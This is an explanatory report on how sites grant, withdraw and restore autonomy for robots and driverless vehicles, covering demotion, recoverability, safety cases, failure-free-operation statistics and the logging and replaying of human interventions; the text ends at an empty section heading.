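The cost comparison changes if a demotion can itself hurt someone. If demoting the forklift might make it drop a load, D could be $5,000 instead of $500, and the warehouse should wait to demote it until the probability of a fault reaches about 9%. It would be better to make the demotion less dangerous with approved exits like those Gill-Lakhowal recommends, which would let the forklift finish lowering its pallet. Each exit also needs a time limit, because finishing the current action could take ten seconds for a forklift and ten hours for a chemical batch.

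Some actions protect people, and interrupting them is more dangerous than letting them finish. For example, a plant controller that is releasing excess pressure should not stop halfway because its monthly error rate has passed a limit. *Physical AI* warns against abandoning a protective intervention at a point where doing so increases the original risk.

Demotion also gives work to people who may not be ready for it. If a shared software fault demotes twenty forklifts from acting alone to acting on approval, and each makes one move a minute, a single operator has three seconds to judge each move. *HAIF* has a similar difficulty because it demotes an AI system when too few people can check its output, yet its second tier requires a person to review everything. In such cases, the site has to reduce the work along with the machine's authority, for instance by parking fifteen of the forklifts.

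Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, count a handover as complete only when the receiving clinician has worked out the current situation and accepted responsibility for it; an alert alone is not enough. If nobody accepts, the alert goes to a backup and the restrictions stay in place. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) requires a robot to remain in a safe state and alert the operator after a failed handover. Liu and Liu also note that restricting a system can harm patients where no clinician is available to do its work. Automatic demotion is therefore safe only if the site has already tested what happens afterward.

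### Safe-SDL and the return of authority

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes six levels, from manual work to full autonomy, for laboratories where software designs experiments and robots carry them out. At level 2 people continuously monitor the system, and at level 3 it works alone within strict limits. A laboratory moves from level 2 to level 3 after enough operations without an incident, "typically hundreds".

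| | Digital Apprentice | Levels of Earned Autonomy | Safe-SDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of promotion | One skill | One robot, one class of task, one site | An autonomous laboratory system |
| Amount of evidence | Windows of a length the user sets | 400 supervised hours in the example | Typically hundreds of operations |
| Failures allowed | Corrections up to a set rate | One intervention in 400 hours | No incidents |
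| Automatic demotion | High correction rate or unfamiliar inputs | Conditions no longer met, near miss or injury | Any safety incident or breach of a limit |

Counting operations suits a laboratory better than counting hours, because a robot may spend most of an hour waiting for a sample to warm up. But "hundreds" of operations mean little unless they resemble the ones the promotion would permit. Three hundred transfers of salt water, for example, provide almost no evidence about how the system would handle a reaction that can overheat. Safe-SDL also demotes the system for any breach of a limit, however minor, which may tempt a busy laboratory to set its limits too wide. Levels of Earned Autonomy instead grades breaches by severity.

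Safe-SDL is strongest on how a system regains authority. It allows advancement to resume only after people have found the root cause of the incident and verified the correction. The Digital Apprentice requires only that the agent satisfy its formula again and get a new authorisation. This is too easy, because the period of poor performance that led to the demotion can become the baseline, so an agent that returns to its ordinary performance appears to have improved. Levels of Earned Autonomy has a better safeguard in *ARC-2*, which requires the next assessment to include every confirmed failure.

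Finding the cause matters because the machine may not be at fault. Weber and Taneja distinguish between a decline in the agent's performance, a change in how people do the job, and a change in what counts as good work. If a warehouse starts to require labels that face the aisle, corrections will jump even though the forklift works as well as before. The remedy is to teach it the new requirement, since rolling back its software would not help. For clinical agents, Liu and Liu require any return of authority to have a stated scope and duration, and they rule out restoring it just because an indicator has improved.

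### Failures that people cannot undo

Before a laboratory robot acts, Safe-SDL's software reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and checks it against the safety limits. Safe-SDL borrows this procedure from databases, where the computer can undo a failed transaction, but a laboratory can't unmix two chemicals. When an action can't be undone, the laboratory has to consider more than the record of past successes.

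Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, propose recoverability as a separate condition for physical actions in hospitals. A system must first show that it is competent. Its authority then depends on whether people can detect a plausible failure, interrupt it, reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and keep its consequences within bounds. The same questions give very different answers for three jobs that a forklift might do equally well:

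| Job | Detect the failure in time? | Interrupt it? | Reverse or make up for it? | Limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a pallet on the floor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put a pallet on the top shelf | Perhaps not before it tips | Not once it falls | Replace the goods, but not undo an injury | Only if the aisle below is empty |
| Load a sealed crate onto a lorry | Perhaps not until it arrives at the wrong place | Not without reaching the driver | Usually | Depends on the contents |

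A thousand successful placements on the top shelf make a failure less likely, but a falling pallet is still just as hard to stop. The warehouse can change the job by closing the aisle with a gate during each lift, which limits the harm, and by adding a shelf sensor to detect a bad placement before the forks withdraw. Liu and Liu apply similar reasoning to a machine that repositions patients, where the hospital responds to a failed recovery test by restricting the action, redesigning it or refusing permission.

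Judging each action separately can miss a danger that builds up over several actions. Liu and Liu's paper on long-running agents describes a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is travelling when a blood test is due. An agent reschedules the test, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step may be reasonable, but closing the task can delete the only reminder, so the test never happens. Nothing irreversible has happened yet, but the time in which a clinician could correct the dose is running out. Conversely, an action that can't be undone may be acceptable if people are watching for trouble and have another remedy ready.

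Liu and Liu divide the remaining opportunity for correction into the patient's physical condition, the availability of people and equipment, and the reliability of the information. A good value for one shouldn't offset a critical shortage in another. A warehouse could apply this to a forklift that temporarily leaves a pallet in front of a fire exit. The move is easy to reverse at noon, when staff are nearby, but not at night, when nobody is there to notice it. Both frameworks are conceptual, and Liu and Liu call for empirical tests of them.

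### Fixed thresholds or a safety case

Recoverability is hard to reduce to a number like 400 hours. The main alternative to fixed thresholds is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and environment. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address. It covers products that work without human supervision, and a third edition added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard therefore fits the last stage most directly, but a site could also use a safety case for an earlier promotion.

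The standard contains no pass mark for the product. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that it concerns the quality of the safety argument, and quotes Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who helped to develop it: "We're not standardizing the product." *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that the people who write the safety case can decide what "safe" means, although the standard gives them long lists of hazards and unusual conditions to consider. Even a case that meets every requirement may be incomplete, since the scope clause reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

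A fixed threshold is easier to check, harder for an eager manager to get around, and lets an outsider compare two sites. But it can be falsely precise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a proposal to promote software agents once people approve about 95% of their actions unchanged, and finds no measurement behind the figure. An operator can also meet a 400-hour threshold by running a robot at night in empty corridors, where the work is easy.

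Thresholds also work poorly for rare actions. A forklift that has to move a leaking drum only twice a year will never build up a convincing record of doing so at that site. A safety case can draw on braking calculations, simulated spills and deliberate trials with drums of water. Someone competent then has to judge whether the combined evidence is convincing, and the company that wrote the safety case often profits from the promotion. Lawmakers have tried both approaches for driverless trucks. California sets a minimum test mileage, while a federal bill described by UL Standards & Engagement would require a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one without the automated system.

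A site can use a safety case to choose the thresholds for promotion and demotion. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case's argument still holds while the product is in use, and it requires action when an indicator fails. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues found that published examples often don't explain how an indicator contributes to safety. They propose writing that reasoning into the safety case and monitoring whether the indicators themselves perform as expected.

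The forklift's safety case might include the claim that it can stop for any stationary obstacle its scanner detects at least 1.7 metres ahead. At 2 metres a second, it should need 1.4 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 0.3 metres for measurement error. The warehouse tests the brakes every week. If worn brakes increase the stopping distance to 1.6 metres, two-thirds of the margin is gone, even though the forklift may still have had no collisions or interventions. Under a rule that demotes the forklift at 1.5 metres, the warehouse would already have slowed it to walking pace and called a mechanic.

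## How much trouble-free operation a promotion needs

A site may require 400 supervised hours before promoting a robot. A robot that needs no help in that time may be very reliable, or it may have been lucky. The probability of such luck is fairly easy to calculate, and the site can use it to work out how long a trouble-free record must be to rule out a robot less reliable than the site will accept.

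### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a robot needs interventions at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one intervention doesn't make another more or less likely. Its probability of getting through T hours without any is e^(−λT). Statisticians set the 95% upper limit on λ at the rate for which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

A robot with 100 clean hours therefore has an upper limit of 3 interventions per 100 hours, and one with 1,000 clean hours has a limit of 0.3. The 95% means that a robot worse than the limit would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean run. The probability that this particular robot is better than the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what engineers had reason to believe about the robot beforehand.

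The care-home scheme behind the 400 hours permits 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or 0.0025 an hour. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes 3/0.0025 = 1,200 hours without a single intervention. After 400 clean hours the upper limit is still 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the permitted rate, and the scheme also accepts a robot that needed one intervention in that time. Each intervention makes the proof longer:

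| Interventions in the record | 95% upper limit after T hours | Hours needed to demonstrate 0.25 per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/T | about 1,200 |
| 1 | 4.74/T | about 1,900 |
| 2 | 6.30/T | about 2,520 |
| 3 | 7.75/T | about 3,100 |

At eight hours a day, the stricter requirement of 1,200 hours takes 150 days instead of 50. Even a robot that needs interventions at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 26% chance of needing one in that time. A site may reasonably accept less confidence if an intervention only means freeing a stuck meal trolley. After 400 hours without an intervention, it can be about 63% confident that the rate is within the limit, and it should state that figure when it argues for the promotion.

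Ten robots with the same software could collect 1,200 hours in 15 days. Pooling their hours makes sense if the shared software causes most interventions, but the total can hide a problem with one robot, such as a worn wheel.

### When a robot can try again

A robot whose true rate is one intervention per 100 hours, four times the permitted rate, will need four in 400 hours on average. It still passes if it happens to need none or only one, which has a probability of e^(−4) × (1 + 4), or about 9%. If the site wipes the record after each failed attempt and starts a new 400-hour window, the robot's chance of passing at least once in ten windows is 1 − 0.908^10, or about 62%.

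| True interventions per 100 hours | Passes one 400-hour window | Passes at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (exactly the limit) | 74% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | over 99% |
| 1 | 9% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 3% |

This can happen without anyone cheating, because an engineer may adjust something after each failure and sincerely believe that the trial should start over. Testing ten equally poor robots once each has the same effect, because one will probably pass by luck and the site will then promote it, believing it is the best.

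Keeping the whole record, including earlier interventions, solves most of the problem. Each intervention after the first then adds 400 hours to the requirement, and the robot that needs one intervention per 100 hours has less than a 10% chance of ever passing. A site can instead allow fresh starts and require more clean hours in each attempt. If it allows ten attempts, keeping the overall risk of a false pass near 5% means limiting the risk per attempt to about 0.5%, which raises the requirement from 1,200 clean hours to about 2,100.

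### Miles without a death

The same arithmetic requires far more trouble-free operation when the event is a death. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that the cars match human drivers would take 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate similar to the human one to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

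California's rules for driverless trucks include a test distance of 500,000 miles. If no one dies over that distance, the death rate could still be as high as about 6 per million miles, roughly 550 times the human rate. The test can reveal routine bad driving, but too few miles are driven to show whether a truck is safer than a human driver or far more dangerous.

Demonstrating a lower rate of common events takes much less driving. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a car with no crashes could demonstrate a lower rate in under two million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Over about 50 million miles, its cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes instead of about 200,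 a difference too large to be chance. This is good evidence about crashes, but it supports a claim about deaths only if deaths fall along with crashes. A car could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones.

The software researcher Derek Jones criticizes the assumption of a 100-car fleet in a mailing-list exchange reproduced in Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He calls the 400-year estimate silly because 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini, a specialist in software reliability at City St George's in London, replies that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all. A fleet of 100,000 is already mass operation, so its passengers would be taking the risk that the test was supposed to rule out.

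Waymo's cars have now driven 271 million miles without a human driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). Kalra and Paddock thought a record on that scale was impractical. The total alone doesn't complete the proof, because their 275 million miles must be free of deaths and come from one unchanged system in unchanged conditions. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

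### Using what engineers already know

The zero-failure bound depends only on the distance driven. But before a machine first operates, engineers have usually tested its brakes, checked its code and run it in a simulator. Bayesian inference can use what they learned by starting from prior probabilities and updating them as evidence arrives. But it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has good grounds for choosing them all.

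The amount of failure-free operation required can depend greatly on details the assessor assumes without evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that must have about a 90% probability of handling its next 500 demands correctly. A demand is one occasion on which a system has to act, such as one pallet move. If the assessor treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only a few broad features of that assumption and takes the worst case for the rest, one version of the calculation requires 49,322 such demands.

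This second method is conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the operating record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to the 275 million miles. If engineers start out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they start out 10% confident, they need 476 million.

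The numbers differ so much because the starting odds do. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so starting at 90%, the clean miles only have to roughly double the odds. Starting at 10%, they have to multiply the odds by 171. The 69 million miles are therefore enough only if there is good evidence for the initial 90%. A company that chose that number for convenience skips 200 million miles of testing without justification.

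### The chance of a safe next year

A site usually needs to know only whether a machine is likely to get through the next month or year without a mishap, not its exact failure rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to answer this question. In the process it calls "confidence bootstrapping", some initial confidence justifies a little operation, and safe operation then justifies more.

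Let θ be the prior probability that the machine has no dangerous design fault at all. If it does have one, let q be the unknown probability that the fault causes a mishap on any given demand. After n safe demands, the probability that the next m will also be safe is at least the smallest value, over all possible q, of

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n].

The numerator is the probability of getting safely through all n + m demands, and the denominator is the probability of getting safely through the first n.

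Suppose a forklift has made 10,000 safe pallet moves, θ is 0.9, and the warehouse wants to know how likely the next 10,000 are to be safe. A fault that caused a mishap once in 100 moves would almost certainly have been noticed already, and one that did so once in a billion would hardly matter. The worst case is a fault in between, which causes a mishap about once in 14,000 moves. Such a fault has a 49% chance of causing no mishap in 10,000 moves and a 24% chance of causing none in 20,000. The guaranteed probability that the next 10,000 moves will be safe is therefore (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487), or about 0.974, up from 0.9 before the first move.

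The same calculation with other priors and longer periods gives these guaranteed probabilities, when n is large:

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault (θ) | Next n demands safe | Next 10n demands safe | All future demands safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.596 | at least 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 0.927 | at least 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | at least 0.99 |

A safe record helps most with short predictions. Confidence in operation far beyond the record comes almost entirely from θ, so a month without mishaps can't make a doubtful design trustworthy for ten years. Still, the method gives much more useful short-term predictions than the zero-failure bound. That bound's upper limit of 3/n, taken alone, allows for three mishaps in the next n demands because it leaves out the possibility that the machine has no fault.

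This reasoning suits rare, dangerous events, not ordinary interventions. A warehouse may have reason to believe that a forklift's emergency braking has no dangerous fault, but it would still expect the forklift to need help occasionally, such as with a torn pallet.

Salako and Muhammad show that if engineers' only prior belief is about the absence of faults, one failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future safety to zero, however many demands the machine had handled safely. The failure proves that a fault exists, and the engineers have not specified how unreliable a faulty machine could be. To recover any confidence, they also need prior evidence that the machine would be fairly reliable even with a fault.

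Bishop and colleagues defend this harsh response for early operation, where a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres should alarm anyone who was promised fewer than one in 100 million. It is less reasonable for a large fleet, which will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe. One death also greatly increases the distance required in the calculations of Zhao and colleagues. With their strong prior, demonstrating a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles takes about 186 million miles if nobody dies, but 3.9 billion if one person does.

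### How fleet growth uses up the margin

Bishop and colleagues define the confidence horizon as the amount of future operation over which the chance of a mishap stays below an accepted level. If a site requires a 95% probability of no mishap, the horizon is k times as long as the past safe operation, and θ determines k. The value of k is 5 when θ is 0.92, 3 when θ is 0.9, 1 when θ is 0.82, and 0.2 when θ is 0.5.

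A site could use the horizon to set an expiry date for a promotion. With θ at 0.9, a forklift that has worked alone for two months without a mishap could keep permission to do so for another six months, and the warehouse would then review its record again. Each safe week extends the horizon, so a good machine should never reach it.

That calendar date holds only if the amount of work stays the same. The horizon is measured in hours, trips or pallet moves, and a larger fleet accumulates these faster. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles operate at a protected site, such as a mine, for two years without a mishap. They accumulate 120 vehicle-months, and with k = 5 the horizon is another 600. Five vehicles would take ten years to reach it. If the operator instead adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet reaches it in about ten months.

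For a fleet that grows at a constant rate from the start, there is a simple formula. Total operation grows with the square of the time t, because both the number of vehicles and their time in service keep rising. The horizon ends when total operation reaches k + 1 times its present amount, so if h is the remaining time,

(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², which gives h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t.

With k = 3, after one safe year, a fixed fleet has a horizon of three years and a steadily growing fleet has a horizon of one year. With k = 5, the growing fleet's horizon is about 1.45 years. The rate of growth doesn't affect the horizon as long as it is constant, but a sudden increase shortens it. If a factory quadruples its output after five years of steady vehicle production, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes three more years of safe operation to recover.

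The horizon also gives managers time to react, so a company may want to avoid shortening it sharply even when the risk is acceptable. In the mine example, the operator could add three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, and the horizon would never fall below about 15 months. A warehouse chain can do the same by moving from four forklifts to eight and then to twenty, instead of equipping every building the week after a successful trial.

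### When an old record still counts

Most machines change before they have the record that these calculations require. The company updates the software, moves the forklift to another building or gives it a new job. The safest response is to start the record again from zero. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, comes close to this, since it accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, argue that starting again throws away useful evidence, because small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do.

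Their alternative is to ask how confident engineers can be that the new situation is no worse than the old one. They call this probability φ, and they describe six kinds of evidence that could support it:

| Why the new situation may be no worse | Why the claim could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| Better methods produced a replacement for the same job | A good method sometimes produces a poor system |
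| Engineers removed known faults | A repair can introduce a new fault |
| Engineers added an independent safety monitor | In rare cases, the addition makes the system less safe |
| The old record comes from tests with more of the demands that strain the hardware | Engineers may have misjudged which demands are hard |
| The old record comes from tests with more of the demands that usually expose software faults | The pattern holds on average, and this system may differ |
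| A product with a long record elsewhere moves to a gentler setting | It may turn out much less reliable there |

The value of φ should come from experience with similar changes. For example, if one in twenty past software repairs made things worse, φ for the next repair should be no higher than about 0.95.

Small doubts about whether a new setting is as safe as the old one can greatly increase the testing needed. Zhao and colleagues consider moving a car to a second city after it has driven 69 million miles in the first without a death, enough to match human drivers under the paper's strong prior. If engineers are certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles there without a death. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than if they had ignored the first city and started over with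 the strong prior.

The two calculations start from different beliefs, which explains the seemingly absurd result. In the first city, engineers began with 90% confidence that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver. For the second, they have stated only that the car is probably no worse than in the first. If they also have direct reasons to trust the car in the second city, they should include those in the calculation.

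A longer old record doesn't always help either. In the examples of Salako and colleagues, the guaranteed confidence in the new situation peaks when the old record reaches about 460 to 530 million clean miles, then falls. This happens because the stated beliefs don't rule out an unlikely combination, in which the car is almost perfect in the old city and just below standard in the new one. The longer the old record is, the better this combination fits it. Salako and colleagues agree that experience would not usually support such a belief, and they treat its appearance as a sign that the engineers have left out something they know. No old record, however long, can therefore make up for a weak argument about the change.

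Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the more ordinary example of an unchanged car moving from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult situations, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so engineers are 90% confident that summer is no worse. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios is 84.4% without any winter evidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. By the paper's estimate, those winter scenarios replace about 120 new summer scenarios.

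An exchange rate of about eight to one is probably a more sensible starting point than full credit or none, but it applies only to this example's numbers. The step from 14% and 9% to 90% confidence is also a matter of judgement. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a clean summer is no reason to think winter will be as safe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

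Waymo's crash reports suggest how much a site can matter. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reported crashes in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026 and estimates the miles driven in each. Dividing crashes by miles gives about 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. The true differences may be smaller, because the paper allocates miles by each city's share of all driving to date, which probably gives too few recent miles to a newer market such as Austin. Even so, a company that used the Phoenix rate to predict crashes in San Francisco could badly underestimate them.

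For a software update, the case for counting the earlier record is strongest when engineers can show that the change cannot make any hazard more likely. Keeping the same safety checker helps, but its whole record doesn't carry over, because a new route planner may lead the forklift into situations the checker has never handled. For a new site, the warehouse operator has to compare how often difficult conditions, such as wet floors, blind corners and people on foot, occur at the old and new sites. For a new task, the old record counts only to the extent that the old task included the same demands.

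The European rocket Ariane 5 reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and a number became too large for the space the software reserved for it. The rocket veered off course and broke up on its first flight in 1996. No Ariane 4 flight had gained horizontal speed that fast, so further successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault. Bishop and colleagues put the probability that Ariane 5's initial control system would destroy the rocket at 100%.

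### What the calculations assume

Every calculation so far assumes that past and future demands come from the same mixture of conditions. If a forklift collects its 1,200 hours on night shifts, the 3/T limit applies only to night shifts. A single test vehicle can't sample every place where a fleet will later work. Strigini accepts that the assumption of stability is normally wrong for road vehicles but still finds the calculation useful as a best case. A record that is too short under stable conditions will also be too short if the software changes every month.

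Whether interventions are independent matters just as much. Suppose they come in groups of four, because one dirty lens causes four failures before someone cleans it. A robot that averages one intervention per 100 hours then averages one group per 400 hours, so its chance of having none in the 400-hour window, and therefore of passing, is 37%. If interventions occurred independently at the same average rate, its chance of passing would be 9%.

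Successes can also come in groups. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider an assessor who has a slight doubt, such as 5%, that test results are independent and thinks that one success may make the next more likely. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's guaranteed confidence rises at first, then falls towards zero. In the extreme case, every test repeats the result of the first, so a system that fails slightly more than one demand in 10,000 would have an almost 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

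Similarly, a forklift that drives the same empty aisle 10,000 times may log only a few dozen different situations. Salako and Zhao note that a record may also be suspiciously clean because the people or software judging the tests missed failures, just as an intervention log may be incomplete. A site should therefore check for both problems before adding more hours. It can count distinct combinations of load, route, lighting and nearby people, and include the difficult ones.

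The prior also needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers start with the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to have no dangerous faults, and then reduce it to allow for doubts about the data. Careful development alone doesn't justify a high prior. Bishop and colleagues point out that the early Space Shuttle software, which was expensive and thoroughly checked, had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

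Bishop and colleagues don't think it plausible that a large neural network has a substantial probability of being fault-free. Engineers can instead state how confident they are that its mishap rate is below some very low level, but then even a billion safe demands can't show that the rate is lower than that level. Bishop and colleagues are more hopeful about machines in simple, protected settings, where a safety monitor may be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. The forklift's braking check is such a monitor, and a warehouse might be able to defend a θ of 0.9 for it. But that figure has to account for possible mistakes about the hazards, such as the check's assumption that obstacles stay still, as well as mistakes in the code.

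## Recording human interventions as performance data

An intervention count depends on the supervisor as well as the machine. A nervous supervisor makes a sound forklift look unreliable by stepping in unnecessarily, and a distracted one makes a bad forklift look safe by failing to step in. Before a site can use the count to justify giving a forklift more autonomy, it has to work out which interventions were necessary and how often the forklift needed help but didn't get it.

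### What goes into the log

If a supervisor presses stop as a forklift nears a crossing, a useful log entry contains the machine's state (software version, position, speed, load and sensor readings), the action it was about to take, the supervisor's reason for stopping it, and the outcome. The computer should save the intended action when the supervisor presses stop, because a forklift may replace its plan several times a second.

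The reason for a stop matters because people stop machines for many purposes. A supervisor might do so because a packer is about to step out, the forks are carrying the wrong pallet, a colleague needs to pass, or the shift is over. Only the first reason concerns safety, though carrying the wrong pallet is still a mistake by the machine.

*Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia collected this information from its test cars. After every takeover, someone had to fill in a form with the reason, the car's position and how uncomfortable the manoeuvre had been. The car could not return to autonomous mode until the form was submitted. This keeps the log complete and means people report each event while they still remember it. The extra work could discourage people from taking over in borderline cases, so a site may prefer a single button for the reason and a fuller report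 at the end of the shift.

### Separating the machine from the supervisor

Reviewers then judge whether each intervention was needed, using a standard the site set in advance. For the forklift, an intervention might count as needed if the forklift would otherwise have hit something, dropped its load or passed within half a metre of a person. If the standard counted only collisions, reviewers would judge an intervention unnecessary even when the forklift would have missed a packer by just two centimetres.

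The reviewers also have to check moves in which nobody intervened. Suppose the forklift makes 10,000 moves and the supervisor intervenes in 80. The reviewers judge that 50 of those interventions were needed and 30 were not. They also examine a random tenth of the other 9,920 moves and find two in which the supervisor should have intervened, which suggests about 20 missed cases in total.

| | Help needed | Help not needed |
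|---|---|---|
| Supervisor intervened | 50 | 30 |
| Supervisor did not intervene | about 20 | about 9,900 |

The machine needed help in 70 of 10,000 moves (0.7%). The supervisor caught 50 of those 70 cases (71%) and intervened needlessly in 30 of the 9,930 moves that were going well (0.3%). The overall intervention rate, 80 of 10,000 moves (0.8%), is close to the rate at which the machine needed help only because the 30 needless interventions roughly offset the 20 missed cases.

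A less attentive supervisor could produce a much better-looking record with the same forklift:

| | First supervisor | Second supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Needed interventions | 50 | 25 |
| Needless interventions | 30 | 5 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 45 |
| Plain intervention rate | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Machine's rate of needing help | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Share of needed interventions made | 71% | 36% |

The forklift had become more dangerous to work near because more of its mistakes went uncorrected, but a site that looked only at the plain rate would conclude that it had improved by more than half.

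The estimate of missed cases is the least certain number in the table. Two missed cases in a sample of 992 are consistent with a total of about 2 to 72, so the first supervisor may have caught anywhere from 41% to 95% of the cases. Reviewers can narrow this range by checking every move in which the forklift braked hard or came close to a person, plus a random sample of the rest. They should scale up only the count from the random sample.

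A supervisor can be right to intervene even when the machine didn't need help. Someone who stops a forklift because a packer seems not to have seen it has acted sensibly, even if the replay later shows that the forklift would have stopped by itself. The site should therefore record separately whether the machine needed help and whether the supervisor acted reasonably given what they could see. If managers criticise supervisors for needless interventions, supervisors will wait longer before intervening again.

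### Replaying what would have happened

When a person intervenes, reviewers can't see how the machine's move would have turned out, so they have to estimate what it would have done if left alone. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail how Waymo did this for its cars around Phoenix. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with trained drivers in 2019, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

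For each takeover, Waymo gave a simulator the recorded sensor data and the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the driver acted. The simulator ran the same software version as the car and computed the path the car would have taken. Engineers then checked whether this path crossed anyone else's recorded path, and counted no contact if it didn't.

If the paths did cross, a simple replay wasn't enough, because other people on the road had been reacting to what the driver did. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind never brakes. In a simple replay, the Waymo car slows down and the car behind hits it. Waymo replaced the other car's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve. If the simulation still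 produced a collision, engineers estimated its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car had hit.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the replay. The full record contained 47 contacts, 18 of them real and 29 simulated, and Waymo expected none to cause severe injury. In two of the 29, the car had touched something even though the driver took over, but the simulated impact without the takeover was harder. A needed intervention can make a collision less severe without preventing it, which is a reason to record whether an intervention was needed separately from what happened after it.

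Eight of the 47 contacts were serious enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and five of those eight happened only in the simulated replays. A record of only real collisions would have left out those five because a driver had prevented them, and there would be no driver to do so once the cars drove alone.

Schwall and colleagues call the replays "informative, but not definitive". Each covers only the few seconds after a takeover, and the model gives every driver in the same situation the same reaction, although one real driver may brake half a second later than another. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way late at night. In the replay, Waymo's car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour. Waymo had assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to react, but an alert driver might have swerved. This assumption made Waymo's record look worse,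 but a different one could just as easily remove a contact. Outsiders can't easily check these assumptions because the models are proprietary.

Engineers can test some parts of a simulator against the real machine. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes trials on a closed course to confirm, for example, that the car brakes as hard as its simulated version. A warehouse could do the same by driving its forklift at a foam block. If a plausible change in someone's reaction time would change the verdict on whether an intervention was needed, reviewers can mark the intervention as unclear. They can then calculate the machine's rate of needed interventions twice, once with the unclear cases included and once without.

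### False alarms and missed dangers

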